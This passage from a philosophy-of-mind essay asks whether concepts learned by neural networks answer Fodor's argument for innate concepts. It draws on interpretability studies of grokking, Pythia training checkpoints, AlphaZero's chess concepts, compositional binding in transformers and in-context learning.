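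By the second phase, the network was making almost no errors on its training pairs, so gradient descent had little left to correct. Nanda and colleagues attribute the later changes largely to weight decay, which shrinks the weights, because the rotation method needs smaller weights than memorization does. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise describes a competition between a circuit that generalizes and one that memorizes. If this is right, the engineers' built-in preference for small weights helped to produce the new features, even though that preference contains nothing about circles or addition.

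However, shrinking weights can't be the whole explanation. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) found the same delay in a network that learned modular arithmetic without weight decay and whose weights grew during training. They argue that such a network fits its training data while training is still lazy, and generalizes only when training becomes rich.

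Kumar and colleagues tested this by multiplying the network's output by a constant, since a larger constant makes training lazier. Raising the constant lengthened the delay and lowering it removed the delay, including in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. Nam and colleagues therefore treat grokking as a case of poor initialization, which engineers can avoid by starting the network in the rich regime.

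Weight decay still matters in some networks, since the ones Nanda and colleagues trained never generalized without it or another form of regularization. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines the two explanations. Training moves quickly to the lazy solution and then drifts slowly towards the rich one, and weight decay can start or speed up the drift. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal role of weight size as still unclear. On either explanation, the jump in test accuracy doesn't reliably show when the features appeared.

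### Following features through the training of a language model

Nobody can yet analyze a large language model this completely. Researchers instead compare checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Many use the Pythia models because their developers released 154 checkpoints of each, covering 143,000 training steps.

In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a series of sparse autoencoders on checkpoints of a Pythia model with 410 million weights. They started each autoencoder with the weights of the previous one so they could follow a feature from one checkpoint to the next. Features for single words, such as "century", were present from the beginning. Others formed during training, such as one that responded to both "authentication" and "getRole()", a piece of code related to user permissions.

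To measure how well formed a feature was, Xu and colleagues took the 25 passages that activated it most strongly at the end of training. At each earlier checkpoint, they compared how similar the model's activity was across those passages with how similar it was across random ones. For most features, the difference grew smoothly over training.

Such comparisons are easier with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for several checkpoints at once and gives each feature a separate vector at each checkpoint. The vector's length indicates how strongly the feature is present. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) applied crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights.

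They found two main groups of features. Some existed at initialization and gradually faded, which fits Heap and colleagues' finding that sparse autoencoders also find features in random models. Others began to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. Before that, the models mostly learned how often words and pairs of words occur. Some of the new features appeared abruptly and others gradually, and most lasted. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was modest (0.31 in a sample of 100), and another language model assigned the complexity scores.

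Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, estimated how much removing each feature would reduce a language model's preference for the correct verb form, as in "the keys are" over "the keys is". After a Pythia model with a billion weights had trained on a billion words and word fragments, many of the features that mattered for this preference responded to particular strings of letters, such as "-ans" in "vans". Later in training, the important features included detectors for prepositions and for plural nouns that refer to people.

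Bayazit and colleagues also studied BLOOM, a multilingual model. Some of its early features worked in only one language, and later ones often worked in several. One feature responded to words for "boss" or "chief" in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi. The words share a meaning but are mostly spelled differently, so the feature can't simply be tracking a string of letters.

Researchers disagree about how suddenly such features appear. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) reports clear thresholds in training time and model size, whereas Xu and colleagues found mostly gradual change. They probably disagree partly because they measure different things.

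A model may contain information that its output doesn't yet reflect. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural from the activity of the largest Pythia model they studied. By training step 512, the probes were almost always right, but the model was still choosing between "is" and "are" at chance because its output layer had not yet learned to use the information. When He and colleagues trained small models with a faster-learning output layer, a similar gap closed sooner. So a sudden improvement in a model's answers may show when the output layer learned to use a feature, not when the feature formed.

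*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar delay in the Pythia model with 410 million weights. A probe's ability to read whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural improved fastest around step 300, while the model's choice of verbs improved fastest around step 1,400.

Wang and colleagues also measured how sensitive the loss was to changes along the directions that a probe used for a concept. They subtracted the sensitivity for a control probe trained on random labels and called the result "Concept Energy". It peaked before the probe's fastest improvement for 11 of 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 of 12 in the larger. This suggests that training acts on a concept's directions before a probe can easily read the concept. But when they used the point at which half of the total Concept Energy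 had accumulated, instead of the peak, it came first for only 4 of the 12 concepts in each model. The probes were also poor at the earliest checkpoints, so their directions may have had little to do with the concepts.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero is a better test than language models, which could be said to get their concepts from the people who wrote their training text. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether its network came to contain human chess concepts. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the co-authors, also analysed how its play changed during training.

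The researchers took their concepts largely from conventional chess programs, which contain formulas for concepts like king safety, mobility and passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop). They trained probes to predict each concept from AlphaZero's internal activity, layer by layer and at many points in training. The probes often predicted a concept better from this activity than from the encoded board position, so the network had done some of the computation.

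Many of the concepts became decodable at about the same time, early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing rapidly. In their summary of these results, Nanda and colleagues put the main period of change between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, and the rediscovery of human opening theory between 25,000 and 60,000. A second training run developed in much the same way.

McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from these human concepts. Early in training, the best predictor was material, the pieces each side has. King safety and mobility became important only later. Beginners often make the same progression, but the order may come from chess itself, since taking a piece has an obvious effect on the game, while an exposed king matters only if the opponent can exploit it. The similarity to human learning did not extend to openings,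 which developed differently in AlphaZero's training than in human play over the centuries.

These results weaken the claim that people must label a concept for a network to acquire it. AlphaZero's designers supplied the rules of chess and a way of encoding the board, but the game results it learned from included no labels for king safety. However, the probes could find only concepts that the researchers already had.

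Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted concepts from AlphaZero that seemed to go beyond human chess knowledge. They chose positions that illustrated these concepts and used them to teach four top grandmasters, who all improved at solving such positions. Four players is a small sample, and practice may account for part of the improvement. Still, the grandmasters seem to have learned something from AlphaZero that nobody had taught it, which is hard to explain if researchers find only what they put into their probes.

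### Whether features built from other features are primitive

If features in a network's later layers are combinations of features in earlier ones, then perhaps training only assembles complex concepts from primitives, which would again fit Fodor's picture.

Induction, the best-known circuit in language models, is a good test. Suppose a story mentions "Nora Finch" and later reaches the word "Nora" again. An early layer has marked "Finch" as the word that came after "Nora". A later layer attends to the word with that mark and makes "Finch" more likely as the next word. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues traced the components involved.

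Ge and colleagues found both kinds of feature in the larger Pythia model. Features that respond to the previous word arose mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which respond to the second "Nora" and help to predict "Finch", arose mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. We would expect this order if the later features depend on the earlier ones, but Ge and colleagues examined only one layer of the model, so they did not trace the connection between them.

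A nativist could say that an induction feature simply means "a word that occurred earlier, with something after it", and is therefore a composite. Modular addition seems an even clearer case, because trigonometric identities give an exact formula for the later features in terms of the earlier ones.

But earlier features can cause a feature without defining it. They cause it if their activity produces its activity, and they define it if its content is made up of theirs, as the content of BACHELOR may be made up of the contents of UNMARRIED and MAN. Fodor needed this distinction because he denied that FUR and BARKING are parts of the concept DOG, even though people often recognize dogs by their fur and barking.

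The formula for modular addition describes how the network computes the later feature, but this causal fact does not settle what the feature represents. What a feature represents depends on its connections to things outside it, on Fodor's own theory of content, or on which correlation explains the network's success, on Shea's. Neither theory requires a feature to inherit its content from the features that cause it.

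The later feature also lacks the recoverable parts that we would expect of a composite. Someone who thinks BROWN COW can infer that the thing is brown, because BROWN is part of the thought. In the modular network, 50 and 80 produce the same angle at frequency 14 as 60 and 70 do (38.2°), because the angle represents the sum. No later part of the network could recover the original numbers from that angle.

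Xu and colleagues found that the directions of many features kept shifting after the features' meanings had stabilized. Different networks can also solve the same problem in different ways. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes earlier work in which some networks learned modular addition by the rotation method, known as the "clock", and others by a different method, known as the "pizza". If both kinds of network represent the sum, the content of that representation can't depend on one particular way of computing it.

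None of this proves that late features are primitive. Some philosophers think that a concept's content depends on its role in a system of inferences. If they are right, the induction feature may well be partly defined by the features it depends on. But this would help a nativist little, because Fodor allowed in 1981 that people can learn complex concepts. If the late features are composites, a network can learn them even by his standards.

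The nativist would also have to identify the primitive concepts. The sines and cosines in the modular arithmetic network were not there at the start either. Each is a weighted sum over the 113 input units, with a separate weight for every number. If that makes them composites too, the only primitives left are the input units, which in a language model just mark which word is present. A learner that builds everything else from these units is much closer to Locke's account of the mind than to Fodor's, on which even CARBURETOR is innate.

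### What the tools can miss

Most of this evidence comes from probes and sparse autoencoders, and both can mislead. A probe may find information that a model doesn't use. Wang and colleagues give an example. Early in training, language models mostly predict words according to how common they are. In the two models they studied, predictions were closest to word frequencies at step 256 in one and step 128 in the other, then moved away from them as the models made more use of context. But probes could still read a word's frequency from the models' activity as well as before.

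A probe can also succeed by a shortcut. In Wang and colleagues' test of singular and plural subjects, the probe was right about 93% of the time, but looking only at the last word before the verb was enough to get 84.7% right. Most of the probe's success could therefore have come from memorizing which words tend to precede which verb forms. To check for this, researchers compare a probe with one trained on random labels, which can do well only by memorizing.

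The features a sparse autoencoder finds depend on its training. He and colleagues fitted dictionaries to the output layer of a Pythia model at many checkpoints. In the main dictionary, 24% of the features peaked early and then faded. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, the share was 0.02%. They also note that dictionaries trained from different random starts learn partly different features. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore warns against treating a dictionary as the one true list of a model's features.

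The choice of mathematical tool can matter just as much. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a network trained on modular multiplication converts it into addition by using a kind of logarithm. Some researchers had concluded that networks learn multiplication by a messier method than addition, because they found a large number of frequencies. The features looked messy only because these researchers had used a form of Fourier analysis suited to addition. With the version suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies remain.

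Labels are another source of error. Bayazit and colleagues found a feature that usually responded to the noun "man" but also responded to the first part of "manned aircraft", so at least some of the time it seems to track a string of letters rather than the concept of men. They warn against assuming that such features match human concepts. Xu and colleagues also admit that labelling features by reading a few examples is subjective.

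Researchers can test whether a model uses the information it contains by changing or removing a feature and seeing what the model does. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", Ge and colleagues found features that responded to plural nouns and others that responded to the end of a phrase like "near the desk". Removing a few dozen of the most important features destroyed the model's ability to choose the right verb form, while keeping only a few dozen largely preserved it. Three different features were each the most important at different times during training.

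He and colleagues got a similar result with only eight features of the output layer. They passed the activity of a partly trained Pythia model through a reconstruction of its final output layer, which chose the right verb form 90% of the time. Removing the eight features reduced accuracy to 49%, about the same as guessing. When they instead removed eight comparable features chosen at random, accuracy was 93%.

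In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of test at successive checkpoints of seven models. They rebuilt a model's activity from only some of its components and checked whether the output stayed the same. Preserving the output took far fewer components than reproducing the activity, so an accurate reconstruction may include much that barely affects the model's predictions.

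Even a successful intervention shows only that a feature affects the model's output, not what the feature represents. Removing the "man" feature might make a model choose worse verbs whether the feature tracks men or the letters m-a-n. To tell these apart, researchers also have to change the input, for example by using sentences about men that never use the word "man", and sentences that contain the letters but aren't about men, such as ones about manned aircraft.

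## Whether learned features are concepts in Fodor's sense

A nativist can accept that training is learning and that it gives a network new features, and still deny that those features are concepts. A smoke alarm responds to smoke and sets off a siren, but few people would say it has the concept SMOKE. A network's dog feature might likewise be only a detector, and a cluster of similar patterns in a hidden layer might be only a statistical summary. Fodor's argument was about concepts, so on this view networks are not a counterexample to it.

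### What Fodor required of a concept

Fodor took concepts to be parts of thoughts. A complete thought, such as the thought that cows eat grass, can be true or false, but as Shea explains, a concept such as COW can't be either on its own.

Concepts must also combine. Someone who has BROWN and COW can think about brown cows without learning anything more, and BROWN COW applies to whatever is both brown and a cow. Philosophers call this compositionality, which means that the content of a complex concept comes from the contents of its parts and how they fit together. People need it because there are too many combinations to learn separately. Just 1,000 concepts can form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three.

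Fodor also required thinking, not just sorting. A shopkeeper can worry about forged banknotes without being able to tell them from real ones.

### Whether clusters combine

*Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* includes a transcript of the discussion after Sourabh Niyogi's talk on invented verbs. In it, James McClelland pointed out that Niyogi's model started with separate blocks and grouped them into clusters, which could then serve as concepts. Fodor replied that if the clusters are definitions, they combine, but everyday concepts such as COW have no definitions. If the clusters are statistical, he said, they don't combine, which is also why prototypes fail.

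To illustrate Fodor's worry, suppose a network scores every animal on how brown it is and on how closely it resembles a typical cow, and that a score above 0.5 counts as a "yes".

| Animal | Brown | Cow | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark brown horse | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Pale brown cow | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

If the network adds the scores, the horse comes out as a better brown cow than the cow does.

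Stephen Laurence replied that when concepts combine, the things that are combined need not be what gives the concepts their content. He was defending theories on which a concept's content depends on its role in a person's reasoning, but the point applies to clusters too. In the example, the scores determine which animals count as brown and which count as cows. Only the cow is in both sets, so intersecting the sets gives the right answer even though adding the scores doesn't.

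Fodor asked how a concept's role gives it content, and Laurence answered that content consists in reference, the relation between a concept and the things it applies to. Laurence only sketched this answer, but Fodor was in a similar position. His own theory bases the content of COW on a causal link to cows, whatever mechanism maintains that link. A statistical cluster could be that mechanism. The cluster would then help give the symbol COW its content, and the symbol itself would combine with other symbols.

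But this reply works only if the network has features that can combine. A hidden unit that computes AND could detect brown cows, but a network would need about half a million such units to cover every pair of 1,000 concepts. The nativist can reasonably ask for a general way of combining features.

### Whether sorting is a kind of thinking

McClelland returned to the subject later in the symposium, saying that what a network learns in its hidden layers becomes what it can think about. Fodor replied that nothing in the theory supported this, because the theory showed only that a network could learn to match inputs to outputs.

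The philosopher Andy Clark then objected that Fodor's whole argument depended on denying any essential connection between grasping a concept and being able to do things. Fodor agreed that it did and answered, "Skills don't compose." For example, someone might recognize brown things only in daylight and owls only by their calls at night. These two skills don't combine into an ability to recognize brown owls, yet the person can easily think about brown owls.

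Fodor was right that a sorting skill isn't the same thing as a concept. But thinking about cows is an ability too, so the dispute is about which abilities matter for having a concept. An image classifier uses its dog feature only to label the picture in front of it. It has no way to represent that a dog is missing or that one might arrive later. Language models are less limited, since they can write about absent dogs and imaginary ones. McClelland's claim may therefore be true of only some networks.

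### Representations that are not concepts

Shea thinks we can answer Fodor without settling whether learned features are concepts. He describes representations that can be correct or incorrect but have no parts. An animal might have a single internal state that means roughly "there is a snake on the ground, climb a tree", with nothing in it that stands separately for snakes, trees or the ground. Shea calls such states non-conceptual and argues that Fodor's reasons for nativism apply to them as much as to concepts.

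He seems right about this. If Fodor's circularity charge rules out learning COW, it also rules out learning to represent snakes in this cruder way, because the learner would have to represent the snake to test anything about it. So if training can produce a new non-conceptual representation, as Shea argues it did in NETtalk, the general argument is flawed.

Fodor's point about circularity doesn't show that only the step from such states to real concepts is impossible to learn. A nativist who says this is making a new claim, and would need to explain why a system that can learn to represent something can't also learn to use the representation as part of a thought.

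### Parts inside a pattern of activity

At the same symposium, Fodor complained that connectionists ignore the logical form of thoughts because they have no notion of constituents, the parts from which a thought is built. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a widely accepted test for such parts, proposed by the philosopher Tim van Gelder, under which a representation is like a sentence if its parts occur whenever the whole does. For example, writing "John loves Mary" requires writing "John".

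The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky showed in 1990 that a network can do without explicit parts of this kind. His method multiplies the numbers for each item by the numbers for its role and adds up the results. Suppose that John is (1, 3), Mary is (2, 1), the role of lover is (0.6, 0.8), and the role of loved one is (0.8, −0.6). "John loves Mary" then becomes a pattern over four units:

2.2, −0.4, 2.6, 1.8

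Neither John's numbers nor Mary's appear in it. But anyone who knows the numbers for the role of lover can recover who has that role:

- 2.2 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 1
- 2.6 × 0.6 + 1.8 × 0.8 = 3

This gives (1, 3), which represents John. "Mary loves John" produces a different pattern, (2, 1, 3, −1), so the method also distinguishes who loves whom. According to the encyclopedia, David Chalmers showed that a network can process patterns like these correctly without first extracting the parts.

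Fodor wanted more than a proof that networks could do this. In 1988 he and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. In 1990 he and Brian McLaughlin added that engineers can train a network to recognize one of these sentences but not the other. They said that a network that handles both does so by an accident of its training. Several critics replied that symbolic programs have the same problem, since a programmer can write one that accepts only "John loves Mary".

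For a long time the experimental results were mixed. In 2018 João Loula, Marco Baroni and Brenden Lake trained networks to carry out commands in a simple language. The networks carried out "jump around right" correctly, although that phrase never appeared in training, but they did very badly on commands longer than those they were trained on.

### Names and numbers as separate parts

In more recent experiments, researchers look inside networks for reusable parts. If a feature is such a part, they should be able to replace it with another feature and get the output that fits the new combination.

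In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer on 17-line programs. One program might include the lines "k = 2", "j = k" and "w = j" and end with a query for the value of w. To answer 2, the network has to follow the chain from w to j to k and ignore lines that lead elsewhere. The chains had up to four steps, and the trained network got more than 99.9% of new programs right.

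Wu and colleagues found ten components of the network's activity that identified the number in a line and 26 that identified the variable's name. They then replaced one of these sets with its counterpart from the network's activity on a different program. The swaps succeeded 92% of the time for numbers and 87% for names. The network had therefore formed separate representations of names and numbers that could be combined in different ways. It also used the same attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text, for two different steps of the chain.

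However, the network didn't always solve the problem this way. Earlier in training it had reached 56% accuracy, largely by giving the number in the first or second line. The finished network still used the first-line shortcut when that line contained the answer, and followed the chain mainly when the shortcut would fail. In programs with four steps, Wu and colleagues could trace the number only partway along the chain. Nearly perfect accuracy therefore doesn't show that a network always reaches its answers by combining parts.

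### Roles that any word can fill

In addition to separate names and numbers, logical form requires places that any sentence can fill, such as P and Q in "if P then Q". Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for something similar in Llama3-70B, a language model with 70 billion weights. They gave it patterns of random words, such as "cup tree cup" and "lamp stone lamp", followed by "fish moon". The right answer is "fish", because the third word repeats the first under this rule, called ABA, whereas it repeats the second under the ABB rule. The model was right 95% of the time after two examples.

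Yang and colleagues tested whether the model represented a word's role separately from the word itself. They made pairs of prompts in which the same word ended an example but had a different role. "Cup tree cup" and "tree cup cup" both end in "cup", but the last "cup" repeats the first word in one and the second word in the other. When they copied the output of certain attention heads from one prompt to the other, the model's answer shifted towards the one that fitted the other rule. Disabling these heads and the ones that use their output quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to almost zero. They had to disable nearly all the heads that had scored low in the copying test to get the same effect.

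The separation was not complete, though. The outputs of these heads were similar mainly when the roles matched, but they also carried some information about the particular word. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why language models, like people, sometimes reason better about some subjects than others. They think their results support Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that human-like reasoning needs some form of symbol processing, but count against the idea that a network must have it from the start.

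In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks on the same kind of task to study where such roles come from. They averaged a network's activity at the third word over many ABA examples and over many ABB examples. Then, while the network processed a new prompt, they subtracted one average from its activity and added the other. The flip rate is how often this made the network give the exact answer that the opposite rule required.

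| What varied in training | Less varied data | More varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 100 words: 5% | 500 words or more: near 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |
| Words restricted to one role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |

With only 200 examples, the networks failed on new prompts, so their low flip rate is unsurprising. The networks with 100 words and two rules are more interesting, because they did well on new prompts despite a flip rate of only 5%. When Li and Webb restricted every word to one role during training and then reversed the roles, networks with a small vocabulary failed. They had learned which words went in which role instead of the rule. This supports Fodor's distinction between sorting and thinking, since a network can pass an ordinary test without a representation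 it can reuse.

The same results weaken the claim that systematicity in a network is an accident. The networks reliably developed reusable roles when the training data were varied enough, and the design of the network mattered much less. Even a plain layered network with no attention had a flip rate of 100% in all five runs. Networks with small vocabularies also developed the roles if training continued long after they had mastered the task.

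The role might still be only a simple switch between "repeat the first word" and "repeat the second", which is far less than a system of thoughts. Li and Webb also found only part of what Yang and colleagues had seen in the large model. Their networks had similar components for working out the rule but applied it differently.

### Keeping track of what goes with what

Even a network with BROWN, WHITE, COW and HORSE needs some way to connect each color with the right animal. Without one, activating all four at once doesn't distinguish a brown cow and a white horse from a white cow and a brown horse. Researchers call this the binding problem.

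Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, examined binding in nine language models with 2 billion to 72 billion weights. In their main example, one text pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie, and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. In the other, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the model's activity at the end of the second text into its processing of the first. The result depends on what that activity represents:

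- If it represents the second pair in the list, the model will answer "jam".
- If it represents whatever goes with Ann, the model will answer "ale".
- If it points directly to "pie", the model will answer "pie".

The models used all three methods. When the text contained 20 groups of items, position largely determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle, where the model often picked an item from a nearby group instead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a formula that combined the three methods and compared its predictions with the probabilities a small model gave to each answer. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula scored 0.95. Position alone scored 0.44, which was worse than treating every answer as equally likely.

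Fodor didn't imagine thoughts being put together this way. A symbolic program links Ann to ale equally reliably wherever the pair comes in a list. But people also usually remember the beginning and end of a list best, and nobody concludes that they lack the concept ALE. The result shows that these models bind items imperfectly and by several methods at once, but not that they fail to bind them.

### What follows from each standard

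Sorting well is too generous a standard for having a concept. Training would plainly produce new concepts by that standard, but even a lazily trained network, which has only reweighted random features, would have the concept DOG if it sorted dogs from other things well.

A stricter standard requires a state that can represent something correctly or incorrectly. NETtalk's clusters meet it if Shea is right about their content. That would answer the general form of Fodor's argument, though Fodor would not have called the clusters concepts.

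If concepts must be reusable parts, whether learned features count as concepts varies between networks and can change during training. Li and Webb's networks with small vocabularies did not meet this standard when they first mastered the task, but later came much closer. Wu and colleagues' network met it for many programs and took a shortcut on others. People also use shortcuts, so it would be unreasonable to require a network to combine its parts every time.

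Fodor's full standard also requires reference, and a network can have reusable parts that don't refer to anything. Wu and colleagues' network would work the same way whatever its letters and digits stood for, just as one network can compute XOR for lamps or for votes. NETtalk's clusters arguably represent vowels and consonants, but nobody has shown that they can combine into thoughts.

Language models are the best candidates for meeting both requirements. Their features can combine, at least roughly, and they learn from text written by people who have seen cows. Whether this makes a cow feature refer to cows depends on the theory of content. Fodor's theory doesn't obviously exclude it, since he allowed in 2005 that an expert could maintain the link between someone's concept and the world. Many people have the concept PLATYPUS only because of what others have said or written. But those people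 could already think about animals when they first heard of a platypus, and a nativist can deny that a language model starts with any comparable ability.

Even if the nativist is right that no present network meets the full standard, this wouldn't show that concepts are unlearnable. The same objection would apply if an engineer gave a network a dog feature by setting its weights by hand, because the feature would be no better at combining with others or referring to dogs. To defend Fodor's conclusion, the nativist would have to show that learning itself prevents features from combining or referring. The evidence on combining suggests that it doesn't, since the networks that came to separate names from numbers, and roles from words, did so through training.

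## Learning a new concept from the prompt with fixed weights

A language model can often use a word that appears in the prompt but not in its training data. A person might type that "flurg" means green, or label a few cards as flurg or not flurg, and then ask which new cards are flurg. This is in-context learning, in which examples or instructions in the prompt improve a model's performance on a task while its weights stay the same.

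Learning a word from the prompt looks more like Fodor's card-sorting experiment than any other way a network can acquire something. When training produces a dog feature, it changes the weights, and the change lasts. With frozen weights, whatever the model does with "flurg" depends on abilities it already had. It is natural to say the model had GREEN all along, and the prompt only showed which of its concepts goes with the new word.

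### Selecting a concept the model already has

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) turned this description into a mathematical theory in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assumed that each document in the training text follows a "latent concept", a hidden pattern that determines which words tend to come next. Short biographies, for example, often give a person's name, then nationality, then occupation. To predict text well, a model must infer which pattern a document follows. The prompt "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was" fits the biography pattern, so the model answers "Polish".

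A latent concept is a pattern in text, so it isn't a concept in Fodor's sense. But the theory does describe learning as selection from a fixed set. The model's prediction is an average over the latent concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

Each concept's prior probability comes from the training text, and the prompt changes it in accordance with Bayes' theorem.

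Suppose a model has three candidate meanings for "flurg" and assigns each label a 90% probability of being correct. The prompt labels a green triangle as flurg, a green circle as not flurg, and a red triangle as flurg. Only TRIANGLE fits all three labels, but its prior is just 1%.

| Meaning | Prior | Probability of the three labels | After the prompt | After the prompt, if TRIANGLE starts at 0% |
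|---|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 50% | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 37% | 90% |
| CIRCLE | 49% | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 | 4% | 10% |
| TRIANGLE | 1% | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 | 59% | 0% |

Three cards raise the probability of TRIANGLE from 1% to 59%. For a blue triangle, the model then gives "flurg" a probability of 0.59 × 0.9 + 0.41 × 0.1, or about 57%. Fodor's complaint corresponds to the case where TRIANGLE starts at zero. The probability of "flurg" is then 10%, and TRIANGLE would stay at zero even after a thousand more cards, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

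Xie and colleagues tested the theory on small networks trained on artificial text generated from five latent concepts. The networks did better when the prompt contained more examples and when the examples were longer. But when the prompts came from five new concepts, in-context learning failed.

This failure supports Fodor less than it seems to, because training on only five patterns does little to make a network develop a way of handling a sixth. The theory also can't show that models are limited to old concepts, because it assumes that the prompt's concept is one of those underlying the training text.

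### Tasks outside the training set

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of training tasks to see whether the limit would disappear. Each task consisted of eight hidden numbers. Each input was a list of eight numbers, and the correct output was the sum of each input number times its matching hidden number, plus random noise. A prompt contained up to 16 inputs with their outputs, all from one task, and a small transformer had to predict each output from the examples before it. Each training run used a fixed number of tasks but new inputs and noise for every prompt.

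They compared the transformer with two ideal Bayesian learners. One gave prior probability only to the tasks in the training data. The other used ridge regression, which amounts to a Gaussian prior over every possible set of eight numbers.

To see the difference, suppose there is one hidden number, the multiplier, and the training data included only two tasks, multiplying by 2 and multiplying by −1. The prompt pairs an input of 1 with an output of 1. With the noise level that Raventós and colleagues used, the first learner estimates a multiplier of 1.99, because 2 fits the example better than −1 does. Ridge regression gives 0.8, a compromise between the example and a prior that favours numbers near 0. If the true multiplier is 1, further examples bring the ridge estimate closer to 1, while the first learner's estimate stays near 2.

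With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first learner and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. To locate the change, Raventós and colleagues trained on more examples without adding tasks. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra examples made the transformer more like the first learner. Above the threshold, they made it more like ridge regression, and so better at new tasks, even though the first learner's method would have given a lower training loss.

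Selection from the training tasks can't explain this, since a learner that only chose among them would give the new tasks a prior probability of zero. Imprecise memory of the training tasks doesn't explain it either, because the transformer also outperformed a learner whose prior blurred each training task by the best possible amount.

A nativist can reply that ridge regression is itself Bayesian, with a prior that covers every task, so the transformer selected from a larger set of hypotheses than the researchers had supplied. That is a fair reading, but the larger set came from training. When Raventós and colleagues drew the training tasks from a different distribution, the transformer learned the method that was best for that distribution instead, so the data determined which hypotheses the frozen network would later select.

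The new tasks also differed from the old ones only in the values of the same eight numbers, so learning a new task is more like assembling LIFT from CAUSE, GO and UP than like acquiring a primitive concept.

### Familiar words in new places

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, studied a case that looks more like learning a new concept. They placed 16 common words, including "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid, then listed the words they passed through as they moved repeatedly from one word to a random neighbour. They gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B only this list, with no description of the grid, and the model had to continue it.

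Park and colleagues averaged the model's late-layer activity for each word and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they differed most. When the list was long enough, the plot looked like the grid. In a similar test, they arranged words in a ring. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as we might expect of two fruits, but on opposite sides in a late layer, as they were in the ring.

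The new arrangement did not always replace the old one. When the words were the days of the week arranged in a scrambled ring, the plot still mainly showed the ordinary order of the week, and the scrambled order appeared only in the next two directions. The model still learned to predict which day could come next in that ring.

Park and colleagues connect their results to theories on which a concept's content depends on its role in a system. If such a theory is right, "apple" may have gained a new meaning for the length of the prompt. But the word may have become only a label for a place, the way a salt cellar can stand for a car when someone describes an accident at dinner. In that case, we would still need to know whether the model represents the place.

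Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that it need not. Copying by induction circuits is enough for the task, because any word that followed "apple" earlier in the list must be one of its neighbours on the grid. Disabling the 32 attention heads that behaved most like copiers cut the model's accuracy from about 90% to 40%, whereas disabling 32 random heads left it at about 85%. Disabling the 32 heads that most strongly passed on information from the previous word cut accuracy to 30% and also disrupted the grid in the plot.

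Arditi suggests that the grid is a by-product of these last heads, which mix some of the previous word's activity into the current word's. The previous word is always a neighbour. To show that mixing can be enough, Arditi gave each of the 16 places a random list of numbers and added the average of its neighbours' lists. After one round, the same kind of plot showed a clear grid. This seriously weakens the case that the plot shows the model has worked out a map. But mixing alone doesn't explain why the grid appears only much later, since the heads mix neighbours from the start of the prompt.

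In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) say they think the model both copies from the prompt and represents its overall structure. They used some prompts based on a grid and others based on a ring. When they inserted late-layer activity from the last word of a grid prompt into a ring prompt ending in the same word, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to that word's neighbours in the grid, including ones that had never appeared next to it in the ring prompt.

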